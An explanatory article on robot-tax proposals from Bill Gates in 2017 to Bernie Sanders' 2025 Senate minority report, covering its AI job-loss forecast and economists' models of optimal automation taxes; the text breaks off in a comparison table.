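# Bernie Sanders' proposal for a robot tax on AI and automation

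## Robot-tax proposals before Sanders, 2017 to 2019

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by artificial intelligence. The proposal appeared in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the minority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (the HELP Committee), where Sanders is the senior minority member. The staff contrasted it with the tax breaks for automation in a law Congress had passed that summer.

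A robot tax is any tax aimed at machines or software that do work people used to do. Designs differ widely, mostly in what they tax (the tax base), which might be the price of a machine, a lost job, or a company's revenue from AI. The idea was circulating by 2016 and became widely known in February 2017, when Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates publicly supported it.

### How the tax code treats wages and machines

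Every version responds to a difference in how governments tax labour and equipment. In the United States, employer and worker each pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on wages, which funds Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people). If a worker earns $50,000 a year, each pays $3,825, so the government collects $7,650 before any income tax. It collects no payroll tax on a machine that does the same job.

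The other half of the difference concerns the tax on company profits. A firm deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them. Equipment lasts for years, and the traditional rule makes the firm spread the deduction over those years. An immediate write-off lets it deduct the full price in the year of purchase. Suppose a firm buys a $50,000 machine, pays the 21% federal tax on profits that has applied since 2018, and could earn 5% a year on spare cash. Five equal yearly deductions, starting at once, are worth about $950 less than a single deduction today. The write-off therefore gives machines the same treatment as wages under the profits tax, and the machine's tax advantage over the worker comes from the payroll tax.

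### Gates' interview

In the interview *Bill Gates*, which the news site Quartz published in February 2017, Delaney asked Gates whether governments could tax the installation of factory robots to pay for retraining. Gates gave the example of a person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory and pays income tax and Social Security tax on it. He suggested that governments would naturally tax a robot that took over this person's job "at a similar level."

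Gates was partly concerned that governments would lose income tax they were counting on when robots replaced workers. He also expected warehouse work, driving and room cleaning to become automatable at roughly the same time, within 20 years, and thought it reasonable to "slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" while governments found out which transition programmes worked. The tax would then pay to move people into jobs that need human empathy and are short of staff, such as caring for the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. Gates wanted government to direct this because he thought business would not send the freed labour to people with low incomes. He also preferred a tax to a ban, which a frightened public might otherwise demand.

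Gates returned to the subject in a 2026 essay, but in 2017 he left out nearly everything a tax law needs, including a rate and a tax base. For the $50,000 worker, "a similar level" could mean $3,825, or $7,650, or that plus income tax, and it could be due once or every year the robot runs. He did not say whether the robot's maker or its owner would pay. In *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, Morris (2017) told Fortune's readers that "a robot's owners or makers" would pay a tax equal to the worker's income tax, but Gates was less specific in the interview. Gates also touched on the problem of definition, remarking that automation takes many forms, such as self-ordering at a restaurant, and asking, "what do you call that?"

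### What politicians did with it

The European Parliament had taken up the question before Gates did. According to Shiller (2017), in *Taxing robots*, a May 2016 early draft on robotics by Mady Delvaux, a member of the parliament's legal affairs committee, raised a possible need for companies to report how much robotics and AI contributed to their results, for tax and social security purposes. The wording had changed by January 2017, when Delvaux (2017), in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, proposed that a tax on a robot's work, or a fee for using and maintaining one, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for the unemployed.

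That was a request for study in a resolution that could only make recommendations to the European Commission. Even so, the full Parliament removed both the request and the committee's suggestion of a debate on a general basic income before adopting the resolution on 16 February as *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017). Prodhan (2017) reported for Reuters that Parliament had rejected a proposal "to impose a so-called robot tax on owners", which overstates what the committee had asked for. The vote of 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, was on the whole amended resolution, much of it about liability, safety and ethics, so it does not show how many members opposed a tax. The robotics industry welcomed the result, but Delvaux complained that her colleagues had refused to consider possible harm to the job market.

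South Korea's government reduced a tax credit that let firms subtract part of their spending on productivity-raising equipment from their corporate tax bill. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017, and its rates ran from 3% to 7% of the investment, depending on the firm's size. In August 2017, Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported that the government would extend the credit to the end of 2019 but cut the rates by up to two percentage points. Large firms went from 3% to 1% and mid-sized firms from 5% to 3%, while small firms kept their 7%, according to *Don’t tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times article by two opponents of robot taxes at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. A later summary by ITIF (2026) gives a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms, but the two-point figure is better supported because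 it fits Yoon's report at the time and Braun (2026) also uses it in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*.

Korea's reform reduced a subsidy for productivity equipment in general, so it was not a tax on robots in the ordinary sense. Robohub nonetheless repeated the press's label for it, the "world's first tax on robots". After the reform, a large firm that bought equipment for 100 million won got 1 million won back from the state, down from 3 million. The net price therefore rose from 97 million won to 99 million, much as if the state had added a 2% tax. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) accordingly write in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* that the reform "resembles a robot tax", which is about right. The reform was not a lasting turn against automation, since Korea temporarily raised the same benefit again for investments made in 2020, according to Deloitte's *Survey of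 Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020).

The episode is still valuable because there is little evidence on what happens when robots become more expensive. Holtmann and colleagues found that automation investment fell sharply in industries with many affected firms, and that the affected firms took on more workers. Firms short of cash invested less. The others bought fewer robots, hired workers, and moved money into more productive uses, which suggests that the old credit had been paying for robots not worth buying. ITIF, summarising the same study, puts the fall in robot installations at 28% relative to Japanese industries and calls the average effect on employment statistically insignificant, so the hiring result looks less certain than the fall in investment. The 28% figure also needs some caution, because it is a very large response to a 2% change in price, and Korean and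 Japanese industry may have diverged after 2018 for other reasons.

In the United States, the idea stayed with local politicians at first. Price (2017) reported in *Bill Gates’ Plan to Tax Robots Could Become a Reality* that Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's governing board, wanted business owners to pay when a robot took over a person's job. Two years later Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York and a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, added much of the detail Gates had left out. His plan, described in *De Blasio Campaign Launches “Robot Tax” as Part of Aggressive Plan* (de Blasio 2020 campaign, 2019), would require a large company that automated a job away and failed to find the worker an equivalent one to pay five years of that worker's payroll taxes up front. The plan doesn't specify whether this means only the employer's share, which would be $19,125 for a worker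 earning $50,000, or both the employer's and the worker's shares, which would be $38,250.

De Blasio proposed taxing jobs lost to automation, which avoided the need to define a robot but required establishing that automation, rather than weak sales or a reorganisation, had ended a job. A new federal agency would partly address this problem. Companies considering technology that would cause substantial job cuts would need a permit from the agency and would have to report the expected losses in advance. To address the other half of the tax difference, De Blasio also proposed ending accelerated depreciation, which lets firms deduct equipment faster than it wears out, with immediate write-off as the extreme case. The campaign expected that change to raise $700 billion over a decade but gave no estimate for the robot tax itself.

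The Fiscal Times' *Bill de Blasio Calls for a Robot Tax* (2019) covered the robot tax plan that de Blasio presented in the magazine Wired. The plan went little further. City & State's *De Blasio wants feds to tackle automation* (2020) noted that a rival candidate, Andrew Yang, had completely overshadowed it by promising every adult $1,000 a month.

### The first exchange among economists

Economists had begun answering Gates within days of the interview. In Fortune on 25 February 2017, James Bessen of Boston University's School of Law disputed the premise that automation reduces employment. He argued that automation makes products cheaper, and that an industry hires more workers if demand grows enough in response. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew because each person used ten times as much cloth.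 Jobs began to disappear only once demand for cloth had been met. Cash machines cut the staff of an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose. Bessen saw similar unmet demand in most industries that were adopting computers, and concluded that a robot tax would slow job growth.

Bessen's argument is about the number of jobs in an industry, and he acknowledged that particular workers would still lose theirs. He expected losses in manufacturing, warehouses and truck driving, and agreed with Gates that workers displaced by automation needed money for retraining. The Korean reform later provided a small test of his prediction, and if Holtmann and colleagues are right about hiring, the result at the affected firms was the opposite of what he predicted. However, a few years of data from individual firms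 cannot refute him, because the gains he described come through lower prices and may appear at other companies.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, agreed with Gates that the problem was serious but thought him "profoundly misguided" about the solution. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, Summers (2017) asked why robots should be singled out, since boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labour, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine. He doubted that experts could distinguish labour-saving technology from the kind that makes workers more productive, or that tax authorities could apply the distinction even if experts could draw it. He repeated the argument in April in Marketplace's *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017), adding dishwashers to his examples.

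Yale economist Robert Shiller argued for a modest, temporary tax that same March. He acknowledged that the vagueness of "robot" makes a tax base hard to define but offered no definition, so Summers had the stronger argument on this point.

Summers and Shiller were more evenly matched on efficiency. Summers asked readers to imagine that 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building them, and society would lose the extra output. He thought it better to let output grow and then share it through taxes and transfers. Shiller replied to this kind of objection that every workable tax discourages something. A lump-sum tax, which charges every person the same amount, avoids this, but no government can impose one on the poor. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, had argued in 1927 that a government does least damage by spreading its taxes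 over all activities, so the fact that a robot tax distorts choices does not show that the right rate is zero. Economists have since built formal models to look for the right rate. Summers' example also depends on a "sufficiently high" tax. A small one would stop only the robots that barely pay for themselves, so society would lose little.

Both men argued from effects on third parties but reached opposite conclusions. Summers pointed out that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit of what they invent, which is a reason to subsidise new machines. Shiller worried about the damage to families and whole communities when many people can no longer find work that supports a household, and he compared a robot tax to the tax on alcohol. Neither tried to measure which effect is larger, though much of the dispute depends on it.

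Summers and Shiller's remaining disagreement was about politics. Summers' alternatives were better education and retraining, wage subsidies for the groups hit hardest, infrastructure spending and perhaps public jobs. Shiller doubted that redistribution through ordinary taxes would last. He wrote that steeper income taxes and a basic income lacked broad support, and that governments that raise taxes on high incomes, usually in wartime, later reverse the increases. He thought voters might tolerate a robot tax for longer, especially if the money went to wage insurance, which helps people who have to start again in a different career. He had little evidence for this, and the European Parliament had just declined even to study the idea. He also did not answer Summers' warning that taxing technology in one country may drive production abroad.

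Other writers accepted the problem but proposed different remedies. A review of the debate by Bruegel (2017), a Brussels think tank, included the suggestion that governments cut payroll taxes, which would narrow the tax gap between workers and robots without taxing robots. Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, rejected the robot tax as unwieldy. Varoufakis (2024) later recalled that in 2017 he had instead proposed making big technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay everyone a dividend.

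## Sanders' proposal, from 2019 to the October 2025 report

Sanders and de Blasio were both running for president in 2019, but only de Blasio proposed a robot tax. Sanders insisted in his launch video that AI and robotics must benefit workers as well as the people who own the technology, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders, AI candidate* (2019). His remedies at that stage were mainly shared ownership and guaranteed work.

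He set them out most fully in Vox's questionnaire *Artificial intelligence* (2019), which asked candidates how far they would hold tech companies responsible for eliminating jobs. Sanders promised to end tax breaks that encourage companies to replace American workers with robots, including one that President Trump's recent tax law had expanded. He did not name that tax break but probably meant the immediate write-off, which the 2017 law had extended to the full price of most equipment. Firms would have to give shares to workers they laid off because of automation or offshoring. Under his campaign's *Corporate Accountability and Democracy* plan, companies with more than $100 million in revenue would also have to put 20% of their stock into a worker-controlled fund and give workers 45% of board seats. For people who still lost their jobs, Sanders offered a federal jobs guarantee, which he told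 The Hill he preferred to Andrew Yang's basic income.

Ending a tax break makes machines more expensive, as Korea's reform did, so Sanders was already willing to use the tax code against automation. This approach is limited because a government can withdraw a tax break only once.

He moved towards a tax in February 2023, while promoting his book *It's OK to Be Angry About Capitalism*. In a passage quoted by Bove (2023) in *Bernie Sanders sides with Bill Gates and says he wants to tax*, he wrote in general terms that as robots replace workers, the country will need to "adapt tax and regulatory policies" to prevent profiteering by multinationals. In a television interview that week, Margaret Brennan asked Sanders whether he agreed with Gates about taxing robots. "That's one way to do it. Yeah, absolutely," he replied, according to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2023). He quickly added that the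 issue was "not just taxing the robots" but whether working people or billionaires would gain from the new technology. Bove's headline, that Sanders wants to tax "the robot that takes your job", is more definite than anything he said on air.

### The argument of October 2025

On 6 October 2025 Sanders published the minority staff's report, a press release and an op-ed for Fox News, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (2025). All three listed a robot tax among his proposals.

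The HELP Committee's minority staff report that since 1973, output per hour has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's weekly pay has fallen by nearly $30 after inflation. They conclude that almost all the gains from half a century of new technology went to people at the top. Their use of weekly pay makes the gap look wider than it is, because weekly pay leaves out employers' spending on health insurance and falls when people work shorter weeks, as the workers it covers now do. Even with benefits included, though, hourly pay has grown more slowly than productivity.

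The staff blame both automation and the decline of unions, from more than 34% of workers in 1945 to 9% in 2024. On automation, they cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries. This is good evidence that automation widened wage differences between workers. It is weaker evidence about the split between workers and owners, which a tax on the owners' gains would address.

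AI would then widen the gap further. The staff use the term "artificial labor" for AI and machines that companies use as a workforce. They expect it to spread in less than a decade, whereas the Industrial Revolution took more than a century. They also think it could take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. For example, a factory worker cannot switch to writing software if AI writes the software.

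To show that companies intend this, the staff quote what executives tell investors. JPMorgan Chase expects its operations headcount to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grows by more than 25%, and the self-driving truck company Aurora advertises savings of 24% to 40% on driver costs. These statements are good evidence of intent, but the layoffs that the staff also cite are weaker evidence. Amazon, for example, had made most of its 27,000 cuts by early 2023, two years before it predicted that AI would shrink its corporate workforce.

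The staff conclude that if owners collect the gains and workers bear the losses, government should tax the gains and pass the money to the workers. That reasoning would equally support a higher tax on profits or large fortunes. They justify taxing the technology itself on the grounds that the tax code already favours machines over workers, a claim they take from a Brookings study.

### What the staff wrote about the tax

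The robot tax appears in two short passages of the 25-page report. In the summary, the staff propose replacing the new tax breaks for automation with a tax "on large corporations" and using the revenue to "benefit workers harmed by AI". In the last of the detailed recommendations, they call for "a direct excise tax on these technologies" and want the wealth that AI and automation create to go back to "the workers impacted".

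An excise tax is a tax on a particular good, service or activity, such as petrol or cigarettes, rather than on income or profit. It is an awkward way to reach the "incredible wealth" of the technology's owners, because a company would owe the tax even if it lost money on AI. The word "direct" is also confusing, since the US Constitution sets different rules for direct taxes and excises. The staff presumably meant a tax on the technology itself, rather than a change in deductions.

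They left almost everything else open:

- **Rate.** They give no figure, and no estimate of the revenue.
- **Tax base.** "These technologies" could mean the price of a robot, a software subscription, or the amount a company uses either.
- **Who pays.** They set no size threshold for a "large" corporation, and do not say whether the company that sells AI or the one that uses it would owe the tax.
- **Who qualifies.** They do not define a harmed worker or explain how anyone would prove that AI was responsible.
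- **What workers receive.** It could be cash, wage insurance, training or something else.

The staff described the robot tax much less precisely than other measures, such as a $17 minimum wage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

Sanders' wording also varied that day. His op-ed kept close to the staff's summary, but the press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), describes a tax on "corporations that replace workers with machines". A hospital chain that bought software to read scans and kept all its radiologists would owe an excise tax on the technology, but nothing under a tax on replacing workers.

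Some press coverage added details to the proposal. According to Fox Business' *Democrats demand ‘robot tax’ as AI reportedly threatens to replace 100M US*, companies would pay a levy for each job they replaced, and the money would help recover lost payroll taxes and retrain workers. Neither passage in the report proposes a charge per job or mentions payroll taxes or retraining. These details are closer to what Gates and de Blasio had suggested, although the press release may have encouraged the idea of a charge per job. Recovered payroll taxes would ordinarily go to Social Security and Medicare, not to the people who lost their jobs.

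Fox Business's coverage of the report is unreliable in other ways. It describes the 20 occupations with the largest predicted losses as the 20 "sectors" that the staff examined. It also quotes a line from the op-ed, about machines making "all the money", that does not appear in the text on Sanders' website.

### The measures around it

The report's figure of $1.5 trillion over ten years is the estimated revenue from ending immediate write-offs and accelerated depreciation, a proposal separate from the robot tax. This change would apply to delivery vans as well as robots. The staff took the number from the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group that analysed Sanders' campaign tax plans in 2020. It predates the 2025 law, which by the staff's account expanded these tax breaks by more than $360 billion over a decade. Part of the $1.5 trillion is tax collected earlier rather than additional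 tax, because a firm that loses the write-off still deducts the same cost in later years.

Workers who lost their jobs because of AI would receive "substantial severance" in company stock, a revival of the 2019 promise. The employer would compensate its former workers directly rather than through a tax, but as with de Blasio's plan, someone would have to establish the cause of the layoff. The staff partly address this elsewhere in the report by proposing to extend the federal law on advance notice of mass layoffs to smaller ones, and to make companies report when automation is the cause. A government could use those reports to charge a levy per lost job, though the staff do not suggest it. The severance requirement could also undermine the reporting, since a company that owes stock whenever it attributes layoffs to AI has an incentive to report another cause.

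The staff also want to widen and modernise unemployment insurance so that people who lose jobs to automation do not fall into "economic desperation". Robot-tax revenue could pay for this, but the staff do not assign that revenue to any programme.

The op-ed's first idea is a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and its fifth and last is the robot tax. Sanders argues that American workers are 400% more productive than in the 1940s, when the 40-hour week became standard, and should take some of the gain as free time. Under his plan, the hourly pay of someone who earns $1,000 a week would rise from $25 to $31.25. The policy would share the benefits of AI with people who keep their jobs, but the 25% rise in the hourly cost of labour would also make machines more attractive to employers, whereas a robot tax would make them less so. Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers,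 it should bring*, reported on Sanders' renewed push for the 32-hour week with Representative Mark Takano in September 2026.

### The forecast of 97 million lost jobs

The report predicts that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. The staff produced this prediction with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They took detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all, from a federal catalogue. For each task, they asked the model whether AI or automated machines could do it within ten years. The possible answers were not at all, with a human involved, partly, or fully.

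The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the occupation's 2023 employment, and added up the results. The totals include 89% of fast food and counter workers (3.3 million jobs), 47% of heavy truck drivers (1 million) and 40% of registered nurses (1.3 million).

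For example, an occupation might have two core tasks and one supplemental task, and the model might rate one core task and the supplemental task as fully automatable, but not the other core task. Core tasks count double, so the score is three out of five, or 60%. If the staff treat that score as the share of workers replaced, an occupation of 100,000 people loses 60,000 jobs. They do not explain how they made this conversion, though it is the most doubtful step in the calculation. If software takes over 40% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, or it might keep them all and have them spend more time with patients.

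The staff acknowledged much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis has the "inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents one possible future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. Sanders was less careful in the op-ed, where he presented the number as a finding of the report, did not mention ChatGPT, and feared that the number "may be an underestimate".

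Three days later, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded with *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025), which compared the forecast with ordinary turnover. Americans leave or lose 4 to 6 million jobs a month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be about a fifth of the total or less. The comparison is misleading because most of those separations leave the job in place. When a cook quits and the restaurant hires another, no job disappears. The staff predicted the loss of the jobs themselves, an average of about 800,000 a month. Turnover does show that millions of people find new work every month, but that helps displaced workers only if employers still have openings for them.

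Rinehart's objection to the method is much stronger. He noted that a small change of approach had lowered earlier estimates of the share of jobs at risk from 47% to 9%. The staff also did not consider whether automation would be worth its cost to a firm, or how firms would rearrange the remaining work. The best reply is that an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. This defends the staff's concern about job losses but not the figure of 97 million, which a government could not sensibly use to set a tax rate.

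Rinehart also complained that the staff ignored studies of customer support, legal work and software development in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most. Those studies are relevant to pay gaps among people who use AI at work, but they provide little evidence about people who no longer have the job, since a call centre's staff can become more equal even as their number falls.

### Job losses by late 2026

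Companies have attributed far fewer job losses to AI than the staff's forecast implies. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while the forecast implies an average roughly 160 times as high. The count is imprecise because it omits vacancies that companies never filled and includes any cuts that executives wrongly blamed on AI. The forecast runs to 2035 and does not require an even pace, but job losses would have to accelerate enormously for it to come true.

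Hiring data support Sanders' case better than layoff data do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not describe a general collapse in work. If AI is responsible for the gap, it matters for the design of a robot tax. A levy on replaced workers could entirely miss a company that stops recruiting graduates, because the company has dismissed nobody. An excise tax on the technology would still raise money from that company, but Congress would have to decide whether a 23-year-old whom nobody hired counts as a worker "harmed by AI".

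### The Senate's first response

Sanders' staff wrote the report for the committee's minority, so it had no legislative force. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) contrasted it with the usual Republican position that heavy regulation of AI could give China an advantage. A few days later, Sanders promised to introduce a robot-tax bill. "Not tomorrow, but we will," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025).

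The senators the paper asked did not split entirely along party lines. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, shared Sanders' worry about jobs but wanted to see the proposal first. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often criticises large technology companies, had not seen it either but was "open to discussing anything". The other Republicans were hostile. Rick Scott opposed anything "called a tax". Ron Johnson wanted a simpler tax code and thought the fear of job losses was overblown, since the country had grown more productive as people left farming. He was more worried about losing control of AI. Lindsey Graham expected a robot-tax bill to be "dead on arrival", a fair prediction while Republicans controlled the Senate.

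In a Senate speech on 8 December, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), Sanders repeated the job forecast and promised "a very specific set of recommendations" on AI soon. He did not mention a robot tax, and the tax bill he introduced in 2026 targeted AI companies' stock.

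## Whether a robot tax would work: economists' models and the problem of definition

When Summers and Shiller argued in 2017 about how much output a robot tax would waste, standard theory supported Summers. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees had shown in 1971 that a government should normally leave firms' production methods alone, even if all its other taxes distort something. This result, called production efficiency, applies to robots because firms use them to make other things.

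If a firm can do a job with a machine that uses $80 of resources or with labour that uses $90, a $15 tax on the machine makes labour cheaper. The firm then uses $10 more of resources than the job requires, and the government collects nothing from the tax. The government would do better to let the firm buy the machine and to tax what people earn or spend, because there would be $10 more to share.

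The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, explain that the government must have enough separate taxes to influence every relative price. For instance, it must be able to tax a filing clerk and an engineer at different rates even when both earn $40,000. The theorem also assumes that the government has set its taxes at the best levels and that market prices reflect the full cost to society. The economists who favour a robot tax each drop at least one of these assumptions.

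### Taxing robots to narrow wage gaps

Rebelo and colleagues assume that the tax office sees people's incomes but not their occupations or hours. In their model, robots compete with routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive.

Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $50. A routine worker makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours. If the government supports people on that income, a non-routine worker can earn the same amount in 800 hours, collect the support and have more free time. This limits how generous the government can be. A robot tax raises demand for routine workers and narrows the wage gap. If wages became $21 and $48, a non-routine worker would need 875 hours to match a routine worker's income. Fewer would be tempted to cut their hours, so the government could afford more support. This works only because the tax changes relative wages. If routine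 and non-routine workers were perfect substitutes, robots could not affect the wage gap between them, and the tax would be wasteful.

When the model is fitted to US data, the best tax on robot purchases is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third, and zero after that. The tax fades because, in the model, people choose an occupation once. Older routine workers can no longer switch, so helping them does not affect anyone's choice of career, whereas generous support for routine work would draw more young people into it.

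Rebelo and colleagues admit that a government would be tempted to break this timetable, since some routine workers in 2038 would again be unable to switch. They also reject Gates' reason for the tax, because in their model automation raises total tax revenue and leaves no shortfall to cover. Their results are hard to apply to AI, since they define robots as anything that replaces routine workers and helps other workers. Software that writes code or drafts contracts competes with well-paid people, so taxing it could widen the wage gap.

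Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, justify a tax for the same reason, but their formulas rely on measured effects of robots on wages instead of a detailed model of the economy. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* reports that they arrive at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation deepens and inequality rises, because the rate depends on how much additional robots would change wages, not simply on how unequal wages already are. Their evidence is the weak point. According to MIT News, it includes a study of robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, which cannot show how AI affects wages.

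Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) adds a third group, non-routine manual workers such as cleaners and carers. Many of them earn less than routine workers, so a tax that raises routine wages narrows the gap between routine workers and higher earners but widens the gap between routine workers and those who earn less. Rebelo and colleagues describe Thuemmel's numerical results as broadly consistent with their own, but his model covers a single period, so it cannot show when a tax should end.

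### Taxing automation because other taxes are wrong

The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff took their claim that the tax code favours machines from a Brookings study, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). The study drops the assumption that existing taxes are at their best levels. It estimates that the effective tax rate on labour, after deductions and allowances, is between 25.5% and 33.5%. The estimated rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law, and more generous write-offs account for about half of the decline.

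Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. If Congress adopted them, employment would rise by 4.02% and firms would automate 4.1% fewer tasks. Congress would then have no reason to add a tax on automation, as Diamond and Mirrlees argued.

If Congress leaves those taxes alone, the best remaining option is a 10.15% automation tax. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. The tax does little damage because the last tasks firms automate save them almost nothing. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, illustrates this argument with self-checkout machines, but objects that the freed cashiers can do other productive work. Acemoglu and colleagues reply in effect that already too few people have jobs, so society loses more from a lost job than it gains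 from such a machine.

Acemoglu and colleagues' automation tax is much narrower than a tax on robots. It applies only to machines in tasks that people still do comparatively well, so a car maker that replaced an old welding robot with a better one would owe nothing. An excise on all AI and automation, the most natural reading of Sanders' proposal, would tax the new robot too. Acemoglu and colleagues would even combine a higher automation tax, of 12.9%, with a small cut in the general tax on capital. Their study gives stronger support to Sanders' separate plan to end immediate write-offs, and their own discussion of remedies focuses on write-offs.

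The exact rates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the draft for the March 2020 conference, the best rates were 9% on labour and 22% on capital. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, traces much of the uncertainty to the assumption that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labour does. The draft uses an elasticity of 0.65 for capital, meaning that investors supply 0.65% more capital when they keep 1% more of the return. Other research that Zwick cites puts the figure between 6 and 14. If that is right, taxes on capital do far more damage and the best rate on capital is much lower.

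Zwick also doubts that write-offs have led firms to replace many workers, since write-offs are worth little when interest rates are low. Studies of firms that bought more equipment because of write-offs found that employment held steady or rose, although one found that firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Zwick still trusts the study's general conclusion more than its numbers. That seems fair, since nobody disputes that taxes on equipment have fallen.

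### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) consider displaced workers who cannot borrow. Moving into a new kind of job takes time, and workers without savings have to cut their spending in the meantime. Firms automate too much because they ignore this hardship, according to a summary in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). The argument supports slowing automation while displaced workers change jobs, but not a permanent tax. It is weaker where the government can help those workers directly through unemployment benefits or loans. If Sanders spent the revenue from a robot tax on such help, he would reduce this particular need for the tax.

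Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the production-efficiency argument to an economy in which AI can do almost all work. In the first stage they describe, most people's labour has lost much of its value, but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that governments should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A tax on a household's robot cleaning service would fit this approach, but a tax on a factory's robots would discourage investment, so they treat it as a fallback for governments that cannot tax consumption well.

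Robot taxes become important in the second stage, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax on these systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

Neither stage describes the economy of 2026. Korinek and Lockwood's argument for an earlier tax comes from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which holds that taxing labour-replacing technology encourages inventors to develop tools that help workers instead. The tax stops having this effect once labour has lost most of its value. A government that accepted all of this would tax robots early to steer invention, stop, and tax them again much later to raise money. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.

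Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make the strongest case for an automation tax. Their starting point is that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker who earns *w*, spending on the industry's products falls by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*,

where *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on those products and *η* is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. In an industry of *N* equal firms, the firm that automates loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. The best tax on each automated job makes the firm pay for its rivals' loss:

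*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

With the model's illustrative values of 0.5 for *λ*, 0.3 for *η* and seven firms, replacing a $50,000 worker reduces spending by $17,500 a year. The firm that automated loses $2,500 of this, and the tax equals the remaining $15,000. Without the tax, every firm automates more than is good for the industry's profits, even if all of them foresee the problem. A tax on profits would not help, because it takes the same share of profit whether or not a firm automates, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A monopolist would owe no robot tax, since it has no rivals to harm.

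The tax should become a subsidy for automation if *η* exceeds 1, which would happen if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs. Ryan Young, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, described a similar future to the Washington Examiner, saying that demand is infinite and will always create other jobs. But unlimited demand does not guarantee that people will do the new work, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite older studies in which displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of pay.

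The model's basic version holds output fixed, which excludes cases like Bessen's textile mills, where lower prices led people to buy more. It also has no central bank, which would ordinarily cut interest rates when spending fell. And it covers only one industry, whereas call-centre workers spend very little on call-centre services, so most of the lost spending would hit other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this makes the real problem larger, but it also means that policymakers cannot use their formula to set an actual tax rate. They acknowledge that job losses have not reached the scale their argument requires, so the argument supports preparing a tax more than collecting one in 2026.

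### Three designs applied to one purchase

Suppose a firm buys a $1 million system that will last five years and replace ten workers who earn $50,000 each. The government could charge the firm the employer payroll tax it no longer pays on those workers, put a 3% excise tax on the system, or make the firm deduct the system's cost over five years.

| Design | Cost to the firm | Needs a definition of a robot? | Needs proof that a job was lost? |
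|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the employer's payroll tax | $38,250 a year | No, but needs a test of what counts as automation | Yes |
| 3% excise | $30,000 once | Yes | No |
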